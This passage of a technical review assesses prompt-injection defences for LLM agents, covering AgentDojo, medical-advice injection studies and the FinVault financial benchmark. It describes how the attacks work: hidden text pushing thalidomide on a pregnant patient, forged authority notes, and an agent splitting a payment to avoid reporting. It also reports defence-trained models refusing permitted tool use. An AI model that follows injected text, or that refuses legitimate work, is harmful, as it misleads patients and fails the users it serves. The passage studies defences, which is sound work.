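*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests nine defences on the benchmarks AgentDojo, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB), but measures task completion only on AgentDojo. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that InjecAgent has no completion metric, so it can't show how much a defence reduces the agent's ability to complete the user's tasks.

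The following results are for the defences that ran on GPT-4o and could handle AgentDojo's multi-step tasks. The attack column covers only the most effective of four attack wordings, which made the message look like it came from the user.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | 80.4% | 5.0 | 8,020 |
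| LlamaFirewall | A model checks the agent's actions | 4.3% | 77.3% | 14.0 | 16,438 |
| Tool filter | The agent selects its tools in advance | 6.8% | 70.1% | 4.3 | 5,251 |
| IsolateGPT | Separate models plan and carry out steps | 0.8% | 37.1% | 13.4 | 4,358 |
| CaMeL | A fixed program controls the steps | 1.4% | 59.8% | 17.3 | 5,083 |
| Task Shield | Models compare each tool call with the request | 2.1% | 83.5% | 17.2 | 501,294 |
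| MELON | A second run tests whether calls depend on the request | 1.0% | 72.1% | 13.8 | 53,338 |
| Progent | Hand-written rules limit tool calls | 0.0% | 72.2% | 4.0 | 8,272 |
| Progent | A model writes the rules | 5.3% | 77.3% | 16.4 | 9,165 |

Every defence in the table cut ASR to below 7%, but their effects on task completion varied widely. The unprotected agent completed 78 of the 97 tasks, compared with 58 with CaMeL and 36 with IsolateGPT. Ji and colleagues explain that CaMeL's program can't change after it starts, so the agent can't adapt to what it finds. The agent completed three more tasks with Task Shield and three fewer with LlamaFirewall, but the margin of error on 97 tasks is wide enough that both differences could be due to chance.

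In the simulated bank, the unprotected agent completed 15 of 16 tasks (94%). The agent did equally well with Task Shield, but completed only 56% to 79% of tasks with the other defences. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few tasks, but the drop across the other defences is consistent enough to concern anyone who wants an agent to pay bills.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. Ji and colleagues note that Progent's hand-written rules rely on substantial prior knowledge, which probably helps explain its attack success rate of zero. But they switched off the parts of CaMeL that need manual configuration, which may have made it look weaker. For all four attack wordings, the unprotected agent's attack success rates match the rounded figures in the original AgentDojo paper, although Ji and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4o. They may have reused the old figures, in which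 case the protected and unprotected runs used different versions of GPT-4o.

The results also show that the false positive rate (FPR) alone is a poor measure of how much a defence reduces task completion. Task Shield raised a false alarm on 75% of harmless tasks in the office suite, yet it completed as many of those tasks as the unprotected agent. When it flags a possible injection, it prompts the agent to correct its action instead of stopping it.

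Time and token figures also need care. IsolateGPT used 46% fewer tokens per task than the unprotected agent, but it failed so often that it used about 11,700 tokens per completed task, compared with about 10,000 for the unprotected agent. Task Shield's average of more than 500,000 tokens is hard to believe. For banking tasks, the paper reports 766,072 tokens and 4.18 seconds per task, which would be extraordinarily fast.

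ASR also varied between benchmarks. CaMeL's ASR, averaged over the attack wordings in each benchmark, was 1.2% on AgentDojo and 7.2% on ASB, where the attacker's tools imitate legitimate ones. An ASR therefore measures how well a defence works on a particular set of attacks and tasks.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Progent with hand-written rules allowed no successful attacks, added no delay and caused only a moderate loss of completed tasks, so it seems to avoid any trade-off, but it did much worse in tests that Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind MetaPI) ran for their survey of injection research. They built AgentPI, a benchmark in which the right action depends on information that the agent finds during the task. For example, the user might ask the agent to choose between two actions based on what a file contains.

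Eight defences were tested on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model. Four changed the prompt or rewrote the input, and the others were a tool filter, Task Shield, MELON and Progent. Progent and MELON cut the attack success rate to almost zero when the attacker tried to make the agent call a different tool. They helped little when the attacker altered an argument, a condition or a calculation, because the resulting call still looked legitimate. With Progent, the agent's task completion rate fell below 30% when there was no attack.

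The difference from Ji and colleagues' 72% probably comes from the tasks. A rule that permits only actions predictable from the user's request works well when the request specifies everything, but badly when the user leaves part of the decision to a document, as often happens when agents process invoices or referral letters. The rules may also have differed in quality, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks.

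The prompt-based defences kept completion close to the unprotected level but gave little protection. Beyond Instruction Override found similar results for spotlighting on newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, spotlighting reduced ASR from 11.1% to 8.1%, and with Kimi K2.5 it made almost no difference (17.4% and 17.5%). Neither model completed fewer harmless tasks with spotlighting.

Some defences also slowed the agent. Task Shield took 311% of the unprotected agent's time and MELON 192%, mainly because both make extra model calls. Progent took 79%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to early refusals. This is plausible given how few tasks it completed, but Progent also used slightly more tokens than the unprotected agent, and an agent that stopped early should have used fewer. Reporting time and tokens per completed task would have made the comparison clearer.

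Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the eight defences combined high trustworthiness, high task completion and low delay. By trustworthiness they mean security together with a clear explanation of why the defence allowed or blocked something. This is good evidence that a defence can seem to have few drawbacks on simple tasks and still fail on realistic ones. It is weaker evidence that the trade-off is unavoidable, because they tested only one model and a limited set of defences.

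Both teams measured task completion only without an attack, so their results can't show whether a defence works like A or like B in the invented example. *Kairos* (2026) also measured it under attack. In one of its tests, agents using an injection detector or Progent had a low ASR but completed only 0.6% and 5.8% of tasks under attack, respectively. The paper proposes a competing defence, so an independent repeat would be useful. Even so, the result shows that an agent can have a low ASR while completing almost no tasks under attack.

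### The cost of training a model to resist attacks

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that defence training can damage a model's ability to act as an agent, even though it adds no extra checks and leaves the agent's tools alone. Li and Zhao tested Meta SecAlign and two older training methods, SecAlign and StruQ, which uses delimiters to teach a model to separate instructions from data. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

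They ran the 97 AgentDojo user tasks without real attacks but added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool results. They also recorded whether the model's first step was a valid action. Before that step, the model had seen only its standing instructions and the user's request, so the tool results could not have caused a failure there.

| Model | Training | Valid first step | Reported task completion |
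|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The SecAlign models refused to act at the first step on almost half the tasks. In one example, the user asked for a report in a folder, and the model replied that it couldn't access files even though it had a tool to do so. StruQ mostly caused malformed output. Li and Zhao argue that after such failures the agent retries and fails in the same way until it reaches the ten-step limit. This fits Mistral, but the Llama model trained with StruQ recovered from most of its early failures.

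The completion figures are less reliable than the first-step results. In every row, the share of tasks completed and the share that hit the step limit add up to 100%, so no task is recorded as finished incorrectly. Ji and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign on the same 97 tasks and found a completion rate of 29.9%, compared with Li and Zhao's 85.6%. Li and Zhao probably counted any run that ended before the limit as complete, even if the result was wrong.

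Meta SecAlign is also the main evidence against a general claim that defence training breaks agents. Li and Zhao report a loss of only one percentage point, but they compare it with Llama-3-8B, while Meta SecAlign is built on Llama-3.1-8B. Ji and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and found no loss in task completion, which was 28.9% before the training and 29.9% after. Average ASR across the attack wordings fell from 6.0% to 2.7% on AgentDojo and from 60.6% to 17.5% on ASB.

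Li and Zhao also measured how often models refused 289 hostile prompts and 61 harmless ones that contained security terms. In their formulas, TPR is the share of hostile prompts that the model refuses, and FPR is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. For Llama-3-8B, SecAlign lowered TPR from 82.7% to 26.7% and raised FPR from 0% to 24.6%. StruQ lowered TPR to 37.4% and raised FPR to 70.5%.

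The rise in false refusals is a serious drawback, but the fall in TPR is harder to interpret. Many of the hostile prompts are disguised requests for harmful content, whereas SecAlign and StruQ train a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. The team also designed the prompt set around known failures of defended models, so the rates may not apply to ordinary use. The reported FPRs of 0.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2% for Meta SecAlign can't come from 61 prompts, because one false refusal would give 1.6%.

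### A proposed set of 55 metrics

No common standard requires testers to report both sides of this trade-off. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by four authors at China Mobile, proposes 55 security metrics for agents, including resistance to indirect injection. It is an Internet-Draft dated 5 July 2026, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is an individual draft, not an adopted standard, and expires on 6 January 2027. Its notice says it should be cited only as work in progress.

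Every metric is a pass rate, the share of test cases that the agent passes safely, and a late response counts as a failure. A weighted average of these rates gives a score out of 100. An agent is in the low-risk band if it scores at least 80 and has no medium-risk or high-risk defects. No metric measures whether the agent completes ordinary tasks, so an agent that promptly refused everything could do well on many of the attack tests. Evaluators can adjust the weights to suit the agent and the industry, which makes scores from different evaluators hard to compare.

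## What have tests in medical consultation found?

Five studies published since December 2025 tested how injected text affects medical advice. All but the first also tested defences, though the second is mainly useful for showing how often injected text changes the advice of undefended models.

### Models without an added defence

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*), Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot. They used 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant patient with nausea and a patient with a tension headache. Each conversation had six turns. At the third turn, when the patient asked for a treatment, software added hidden text to the patient's message. The text promoted an unsafe product, either by fitting it to the patient's circumstances or by citing invented studies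 and guidelines. The team checked whether the model recommended the product at the fourth turn, and whether it still did so at the sixth, after the patient had asked about safety.

Three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) each ran every scenario three times with the attack and three times without it. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 conversations without the attack (3.7%). The unsafe advice persisted to the sixth turn in 75 of the attacked conversations (69.4%).

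The 94.4% success rate covers attacks promoting products that differ greatly in danger. Five of the 12 scenarios promote red ginseng, and all 45 of those attacks succeeded. Another promotes thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend it all three times, while the other two models recommended it all six times. Some of the inappropriate opioid recommendations didn't depend on the attack. At the sixth turn, the models made them in 18 of 36 conversations with an attack and 10 of 36 without one.

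Two results in the paper's breakdown by level of harm seem to be swapped. The paper reports 33 successful attacks out of 36 at the highest level and 42 out of 45 at the next, but its list of scenarios implies 45 attacks at the highest level and 36 at the next.

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues ran the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, this time adding the hidden text to the patient's first message. The attack succeeded five times out of five on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and four times out of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the models recommended thalidomide without the hidden text. Five runs are enough to show that a model is vulnerable, but too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since four successes out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 96%.

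The attacker in this study could be a malicious browser extension that changes the patient's message before it reaches the model. A defence that checks only documents, and not the user's message, would miss this attack.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a much larger set of cases. It ran four of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The test used 10,932 multiple-choice questions, with a false statement written to support each wrong option, 48,889 statements in all. Adding one false statement to each question cut average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models abandoned 51.5% of their originally correct answers, and in 45.4% of cases (the TASR) they switched to the option that the statement supported. Most of the lost answers therefore came from models accepting the false claim, not from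 general confusion.

False claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, overturned 69.5% of correct answers. When a true statement for the right option appeared alongside a false one for every wrong option, the models changed only 18.7% of their correct answers. A false note may therefore do less damage in a record that also contains accurate ones.

High accuracy didn't guarantee resistance to false statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at high reasoning effort, answered 83.5% of the original questions correctly but abandoned 65.0% of those answers. GPT-5.4, at medium effort, answered 81.3% correctly and abandoned 36.1% of those answers. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, because clinicians who reviewed a sample of the questions confirmed in only 84.3% of 89 reviews that the original answer was still correct after the false statement.

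Zhou and colleagues also tried defences that change the prompt. According to Sakib and colleagues, these lowered attack success but didn't stop it.

### When a poisoned document reaches the model

MPIB comes from Lee and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the simulated conversations. It has 9,697 cases, of which 644 are direct attacks and 582 are indirect. The other 8,471 are harmless or borderline questions, which help show whether a defence makes a model refuse too often. The published results use a tenth of the cases, with only 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks for each model, so one answer changes a model's rate for either type of attack by about 1.5 percentage points.

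Because every indirect case already includes a poisoned document, MPIB measures P(harm | retrieved), the probability of harm once the search step has returned one. The overall risk to a patient is then:

P(harm from a poisoned document) = P(retrieved) × P(harm | retrieved)

Llama-3.1-70B gave a severely harmful answer in 37.5% of the indirect cases. At that rate, if a hospital's search returned a poisoned document for one query in 1,000, about four queries in 10,000 would get a severely harmful answer.

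Leaving out the search step makes models and defences easier to compare, because all of them are tested on the same hostile text. But the test then can't measure the benefit of a defence that keeps poisoned documents out of the collection or ranks them too low to be seen.

The comparison between direct and indirect attacks is less reliable because the two groups mostly cover different topics. Of the 644 direct attacks, 600 concern emergency triage, whereas 548 of the 582 indirect attacks concern guidelines and research evidence. Bad advice in an emergency is more likely to cause severe harm, so some of the difference in harm probably comes from the topic of the questions rather than how the attack was delivered.

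### Moderate and severe harm

MPIB's ASR counts answers with moderate harm or worse, and its CHER counts only severe harm. On average across the 13 undefended models, ASR was 88.6% and CHER was 79.9% under direct attack, compared with 66.3% and 28.0% under indirect attack. More than half of the successful indirect attacks therefore produced answers with only moderate harm. According to Lee and colleagues, these answers more often contain misleading framing or citations than dangerous advice that a patient could act on.

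The difference was even larger for a newer model. In July 2026 the team tested GPT-5.5 without a defence and found severe harm in 62.7% of direct attacks but in none of the 64 indirect cases. The indirect cases still led to moderate harm 40.6% of the time, though the judge classed 81.2% of the model's answers to them as refusals. These two rates add up to more than 100%, so at least 14 answers were both refusals and moderately harmful. A model can presumably decline to recommend a treatment and still repeat a false claim about it.

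### What MPIB's four defences did

Lee and colleagues tested four simple defences. The first was a stronger system prompt that ranked the developer's instructions above anything in the retrieved documents. The second used a small model to rewrite the user's message and remove hostile demands. The third used the same model to remove instructions from the retrieved documents. The fourth combined the second and third. These are the average rates across the 13 models.

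| Defence | Direct attack: severe harm | Direct attack: moderate or worse | Indirect attack: severe harm | Indirect attack: moderate or worse | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 88.6% | 28.0% | 66.3% | 9.6% |
| Stronger system prompt | 80.0% | 88.4% | 26.9% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Message rewriting | 69.3% | 85.2% | 26.2% | 70.9% | 9.8% |
| Document cleaning | 79.9% | 88.6% | 25.2% | 66.5% | 9.6% |
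| Rewriting and cleaning | 73.5% | 86.8% | 24.3% | 64.2% | 11.6% |

Message rewriting lowered the rate of severe harm from direct attacks for all 13 models, which makes sense because the attack is in the message being rewritten. But it raised the ASR of indirect attacks for all 13 models, by one to five cases each. In indirect attacks the user's message is harmless, so rewriting it could only lose information.

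The averages combine very different results for individual models. The combined defence cut the rate of severe harm from indirect attacks on Meditron-70B from 53.1% to 37.5%, but raised the model's refusal rate on harmless questions from 16.0% to 33.6%. Document cleaning raised the rate of severe harm for another medical model, MMed-Llama-3-8B, from 64.1% to 75.0%.

Some of the improvements may not be real, because MPIB counts unusable judgments as severe harm. With message rewriting, Qwen-2.5-72B's severe-harm count under direct attack fell from 44 to 34 out of 67, but the published figures imply that ten of the original 44 were unusable judgments. Llama-3.1-70B's count fell from 58 to 46, and 35 of the original 58 were unusable. For both models, the whole improvement could have come from the judge producing fewer unusable judgments.

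The combined defence appeared to cut cases of severe harm from indirect attacks on MedGemma-27B from 17 to six, but the judge had rated only two of the 17 as severe. The evidence of improvement is stronger for Meditron-70B, whose count fell from 34 to 24. Only five of the 34 were unusable, so at least five fewer answers were severely harmful.

Lee and colleagues also found that rescoring the same answers in other ways changed the rates by an average of 11.5 or 18.5 percentage points, depending on the method. No defence in the table had an average effect that large. Lee and colleagues describe the rewriting and cleaning defences as diagnostic tools that aren't ready for clinical use.

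Defences sometimes made Llama-3.1-8B's responses worse. When the team excluded unusable judgments, the model resisted direct attacks best with no defence. In 14 cases it answered safely without a defence but harmfully after message rewriting, because the rewriting had removed the patient's history and left the attacker's demand. In another 42 cases, a defence made the model refuse a harmless or borderline question.

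### Limiting what an agent can reach

Kearns tested a larger change, a complete redesign of an application that writes hospital reports. Some of the reports cover patients with suspected Covid-19 and draw on a chest X-ray. In the original version, one agent had access to every tool, and the application kept the prompt in the user's browser, where a logged-in user could change it. All requests also shared one conversation, so an injection in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report.

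The redesign divides the work among four agents. Each can call only the tools on a fixed list and receives only the data it needs, so the agent that looks up similar X-rays never receives the patient's personal details. The server builds the prompts, and the agents keep no conversation history. A detector screens the report request, including the text fields of the patient's record, for phrases that resemble known injections.

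Kearns wrote 20 attacks that used the free-text fields of a record and 20 that used the collection of reference X-rays. He tested each attack once on each of five small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, in both the original and redesigned versions of the application. Another 20 attacks changed the request in the user's browser and succeeded 59% of the time in the original version. Kearns didn't run these on the redesigned version because it prevents such changes. In total, there were 500 trials.

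The redesign reduced ASR from 31% to 10% for poisoned X-ray records and from 42% to 25% for injected record fields. Both differences remain statistically significant after accounting for the same attacks being used on five models. The results depended heavily on the attacker's goal.

| Attacker's goal | Where the text was | Trials in each version | Successes, original | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
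| Change the diagnosis | Record fields | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Change the diagnosis | X-ray collection | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Disclose data or hidden prompts | Either | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Misuse a tool | Either | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report | Either | 25 | 10 | 0 |

Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the diagnosis or the stated probability of Covid-19. None disclosed a patient's record.

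Least privilege removes abilities the agent doesn't need, so an agent can't disclose a record it can't read, whatever instructions the injected text contains. In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the model still tried to make the forbidden call and the application blocked it, so the models hadn't become harder to fool.

An attack on the diagnosis needs no extra access, because the agent already has to read the clinician's notes and state a diagnosis. The application can't remove either ability without making the agent useless. Two of the attacks looked like physicians' notes giving a specific probability of Covid-19. They got past the detector and succeeded on all five models in both versions.

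The overall attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on the mix of attack goals. Only 30 of the 100 trials that used record fields were attempts to change the diagnosis. If all 100 had been, the redesign would have reduced ASR from about 77% to 73%, rather than from 42% to 25%.

Attacks on the diagnosis through the X-ray collection did become less successful. Kearns suggests that the agent writing the report was better protected because it received a structured summary from another agent instead of the raw text, but the application didn't log enough to confirm this. Kearns also proposes a defence that nobody has tested yet, in which ordinary code copies the X-ray classifier's result into the report after the model has finished, so that injected text can't change it.

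The redesign also improved the reports. Across 800 reports generated without an attack, the share that were accurate rose from 72.5% to 86.5%. To count as accurate, a report had to be produced with the right tools, have every mandatory field filled in, represent any Covid-19 results correctly and contain nothing invented. Fewer runs crashed, but this explains at most 17 of the 56 additional accurate reports. Giving each agent a smaller task may explain some of the rest. The main drawback was that the median report took 5 to 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report.

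The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had succeeded against the original version, but it isn't clear which of its parts stopped them. The detector accounts for at most six and the lists of permitted tools for another six. Kearns can't attribute the remaining 31 to a particular control. He also scored the attacks alone, knowing which version he was scoring, and he works for a partner of the company whose platform he used. A second scorer would be most useful for the attacks through record fields, where success was sometimes a matter of judgment.

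### Why discussion among agents didn't help

Sakib and colleagues looked for a defence against the kind of attack that the Kearns redesign let through. They first used two systems to test whether agents could protect one another by discussing a case. MDAgents rates the difficulty of a case and gives it to a single clinician agent or a team. In MedAgents, specialist agents discuss the case until they agree.

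One test used 591 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and added a passage supporting a wrong answer to the end of each patient record. Two of the eight kinds of passage gave the model instructions, and the other six were written to persuade it, for example by reporting a consensus among specialists.

With Qwen3.8-27B, TASR was 28.7% for a single agent, 26.8% for MDAgents and 21.7% for MedAgents. With Llama-3.3-70B, MDAgents did worse than a single agent, with a TASR of 60.9% compared with 52.2%.

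Discussion helps when the agents make different mistakes, because the majority can outvote the one that is wrong. Here, all the agents read the same poisoned record. The attack raised the share of cases in which most agents in a Llama team agreed on a wrong answer from about a fifth to almost two thirds. Under attack, that wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's.

### Separating findings from judgments

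The defence from Sakib and colleagues relies on the fact that models can often recognise an injected passage as unsupported when asked to check it, even if they followed it when deciding the case. After a system had followed an injected passage, the team asked the same model to check that passage against the patient's findings, and the model rejected it 84% to 89% of the time.

The defence makes that check a separate task. It starts after the system has given an answer and has four steps:

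1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as an observation or an interpretation. Observations are symptoms, medical history, examination findings and test results. Interpretations are diagnoses, recommendations, instructions and general medical claims.
2. A larger model checks whether any interpretation supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
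3. Otherwise, the larger model judges each interpretation using the observations and its own medical knowledge. It doesn't see the system's answer, and its prompt tells it to ignore who made the claim.
4. The defence deletes the interpretations that fail, and the system answers again. If none fail, the original answer stands.

In the case of the HIV-exposed newborn, the record lists the mother's viral load as detectable. It also contains a genuine judgment that the baby is at high risk and an injected note recommending reassurance. The checker accepts the judgment and rejects the note, and the system goes back to recommending preventive medication.

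The labelling step prevents the injected note from being used as evidence for its own claims. In a test of 100 questions, removing this step raised the success rate of the false expert consensus attack from 10% to between 33% and 40%.

These are the results for MDAgents on Llama, the system that was easiest to attack. The first two columns are averages for each type of attack.

| Defence | TASR, instructions | TASR, persuasion | TASR, all eight attacks | Accuracy without an attack |
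|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 48.4% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Sandwiching | 95.8% | 42.1% | 55.5% | 78.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 73.6% | 48.3% | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.0% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor | 2.3% | 31.1% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Checking judgments | 14.8% | 5.0% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

PromptGuard 2, a classifier trained to detect injections, stopped every attack that gave an instruction and none that used persuasion. PromptArmor was the best of the earlier defences, but it let through almost a third of the persuasive attacks. The new defence stopped nearly all the persuasive attacks, but was worse than either detector against instructions. On these figures, PromptArmor would have a lower overall TASR than the new defence if more than about two thirds of attacks were instructions. The two defences check for different things, so running both might work better than either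 alone, but the team didn't test that.

The new defence also worked on questions from MedMisBench. With MDAgents on Qwen, TASR was 25.5% to 36.1% without the defence, depending on the set of questions, and 3.8% to 5.4% with it. PromptArmor flagged none of the passages from MedMisBench or MPIB, because they contain claims and recommendations rather than instructions to the model.

The benefit was smaller on MPIB, where the system writes a free-text answer. The share of answers with moderate harm or worse fell from 26.5% to 14.1% with Qwen and from 33.3% to 19.9% with Llama. The share with severe harm fell from 10.0% to 2.1% with Llama. Qwen was both the checker and the judge, which could have favoured the defence, but the fall for the Qwen system was similar when a second model, from another developer, judged the answers.

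All these results are for static attacks, and attackers who could revise their text after seeing the system's answer succeeded more often. The defence also assumes that the patient's findings are correct, so if an attacker changes a laboratory value, the checker will use the false value as evidence.

### The loss of true notes

A defence that removes false notes can also remove true ones. To measure this, Sakib and colleagues added notes that supported the correct answer. With MDAgents on Qwen, accuracy on the MedQA questions was 89% without a note, 98% with a true note, and 93% with a true note and the defence running.

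The loss was much larger on the hardest questions in MedMisBench, which are based on expert-level problems. Accuracy on these was 37% without a note, 83% with a true note, and 52% with both a true note and the defence. The defence removed about two thirds of the benefit of the true notes.

The checker keeps a note only if the model can confirm it, so it tends to remove notes containing information the model lacks. Of the true notes whose removal led to a wrong answer, 92% belonged to questions that the system also got wrong without a note. This is a serious problem for clinical use, because doctors ask for a specialist's opinion mainly when they don't know the answer. One proposed fix is to give the checker access to trusted clinical sources, which might help it confirm more of these notes.

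Deleting every judgment in a suspicious record would be worse. In a test on 50 of the hardest questions, when the note was true, accuracy was 52% with the checker and 40% without it. The defence costs about $2 per 1,000 records to run, so its main drawback is that it removes useful information.

### Exam questions and real records

None of the five studies used real patient records. The simulated conversations followed a script, and Kearns invented the patients in his records, although the X-rays came from a public dataset. The other three studies used questions from MedQA, so their results are less independent than they may seem.

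This probably affects the results for the checking defence most. On records without injected text, it intervened in about 1% of cases and changed 0.2% of correct answers. But an exam question mostly lists findings and leaves the judgment to the candidate, so the defence has little to remove. A real record contains years of diagnoses, plans and opinions, many of which depend on findings that appear elsewhere or that nobody wrote down. The defence would have to assess many more true judgments, often with less evidence for each.

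Real records could also make attacks less effective. In most of these tests, the injected passage was the only opinion on the question, whereas a hospital record might contain several accurate notes that contradict it. In MedMisBench, models abandoned far fewer correct answers when a true statement appeared beside the false ones, which suggests that accurate notes would help.

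## What have tests in financial services and advice found?

Many attacks on financial agents are easier to score than attacks that change a diagnosis, because they leave a database record, such as an approved loan or a payment. FinVault, a benchmark from January 2026, uses such records to test agents on a wide range of financial work.

### How FinVault works

*FinVault* has 31 scenarios based on real regulatory cases, including loan approval, insurance claims, fund sales and international payments. In each scenario, the agent works in a simulated system with a database it can change, permission checks, compliance rules and an audit log. Each scenario has three to five weaknesses, for a total of 107. Each weakness is a way to make the agent break a rule, for example by approving a loan above the limit. Breaches of regulations or internal policy account for 37 weaknesses and fraudulent approvals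 for 30. The rest involve bypassed permissions (19), leaked information (13) and evaded audits (8).

Compliance professionals and security researchers wrote the first attacks, language models produced variants, and security experts checked them. Each weakness is tested with one attack from each of eight techniques, including forged system messages, role play, claims of authority and emotional appeals. Each weakness also has one harmless request to measure false alarms.

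All 856 attacks in FinVault arrive in the user's request, so it tests direct injection by a dishonest customer or someone posing as a colleague. It doesn't test whether a defence would catch hostile text in a bank statement or an invoice.

A program decides whether an attack succeeded by checking the arguments of the agent's tool calls, the changes in the system's state and the conversation. According to the formal definition, all three must indicate a violation of the same condition. In one scenario, the agent reviews international payments and can split a large one into smaller ones, which can keep each below the amount that a bank must report. The attacker presented the request as a system test that would move no real money, and the agent split a payment of 1,000,000 into ten, a forbidden tool call that is easy to detect.

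### The investment adviser

This method is harder to apply in another scenario, where the agent advises clients on securities. The weakness is that it might base its advice on inside information, meaning unpublished facts that would move a share price. The attacker claims to be writing an academic paper, asks hypothetically how an adviser would position clients before a company announces good news, and requests specific shares and timing.

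The agent answers that investors often buy before such an announcement and recommends accumulating an unnamed stock ahead of strong earnings. FinVault counts the agent as compromised because the advice is specific enough to act on and relies on non-public information.

The example contains only a text reply, with no tool call or database change, so it isn't clear how it meets all three conditions. The verdict seems to depend on what the reply says, as in medicine. The verdict is also debatable, because the company is imaginary and the agent had no inside information to disclose. In a third example, a bereaved customer asks for an insurance payment before sending the documents. The agent refuses but offers to speed up the review, and the team classes the result as a partial success, a category that ASR doesn't have.

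### How the models compared

The team tested ten models without an added defence.

| Model | ASR | Weaknesses opened by at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41.1% |
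| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

The two metrics rank the models differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest ASR (57 successful attacks, compared with 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5), but Sonnet has fewer weaknesses that any attack could exploit (22, compared with 28 for Haiku). These differences are too small to show that either model is safer. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B-A22B also change places between the two columns. A bank that expects attackers to keep trying until something works should care more about the second column.

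Some of the paper's conclusions don't match its tables. The text reports an attack success rate of 64.5% for gradually escalating requests on Qwen3-Max and concludes that checking one message at a time isn't enough. The table gives 38.3%, which ties for the lowest of the eight techniques on that model. The conclusion may still be right, but the figure in the table doesn't support it.

Attacks adapted to finance succeeded only slightly more often than technical ones, although the paper also concludes that they are much more dangerous. Averaged over the ten models, claims of authority succeeded 25.0% of the time and emotional appeals 27.6%, compared with 21.5% for encoded text and 23.4% for embedded tool commands. Role play succeeded most often, at 33.2%, but the paper classes it as a general jailbreaking technique.

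The comparison between insurance and credit has a more basic problem, because the two groups may be mislabelled. The ASR on Qwen3-Max was 65.2% for insurance and 41.3% for credit, and insurance had the higher rate for nine of the ten models. FinVault suggests that credit decisions follow numerical limits, while insurance claims leave more room for interpretation, exceptions and urgency. This is plausible, and in one example the agent refused an oversized loan by citing a fixed limit. However, the paper's list of scenarios puts the review of insurance claims under credit. Its insurance group has no insurance work and contains supply-chain finance, the valuation of wealth products, debt collection and trust products. The reported percentages fit the case counts in this list, so the mislabelling may explain the gap.

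There appear to be no FinVault results for models released since the paper came out, so the rates in the table are a poor guide to the risk from the models banks can use now.

### Detectors tested on their own

The FinVault team also tested three detectors on the attacks and the harmless requests.

| Detector | Attacks flagged (TPR) | Harmless requests flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
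| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.2% |

Llama Guard 3 flagged harmless requests more often than attacks, so it did worse than flagging requests at random. A message asking a colleague to complete a loan approval may not fit any of the Llama Guard models' harm categories. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, an openly available safety model from OpenAI, used a custom policy covering six financial risks but caught the fewest attacks. The paper recommends Llama Guard 4 as the most practical of the three, although it would interrupt three in ten legitimate requests.

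These scores measure only the detectors. The paper doesn't report the protected agent's attack success rate (ASR) or how many tasks it completes, and the scores aren't enough to calculate either. Suppose an unprotected agent has an ASR of a, and a detector blocks a share d of the same attacks. The protected agent's ASR can be anywhere from max(0, a − d) to min(a, 1 − d), depending on how many of the blocked attacks would have succeeded.

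With Llama Guard 4 as the detector, the remaining attack success rate could be between 0% and 38.9% for Qwen3-Max and between 0% and 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the detector might therefore bring no benefit while still flagging 29.9% of harmless requests.

### Defences running with the agent

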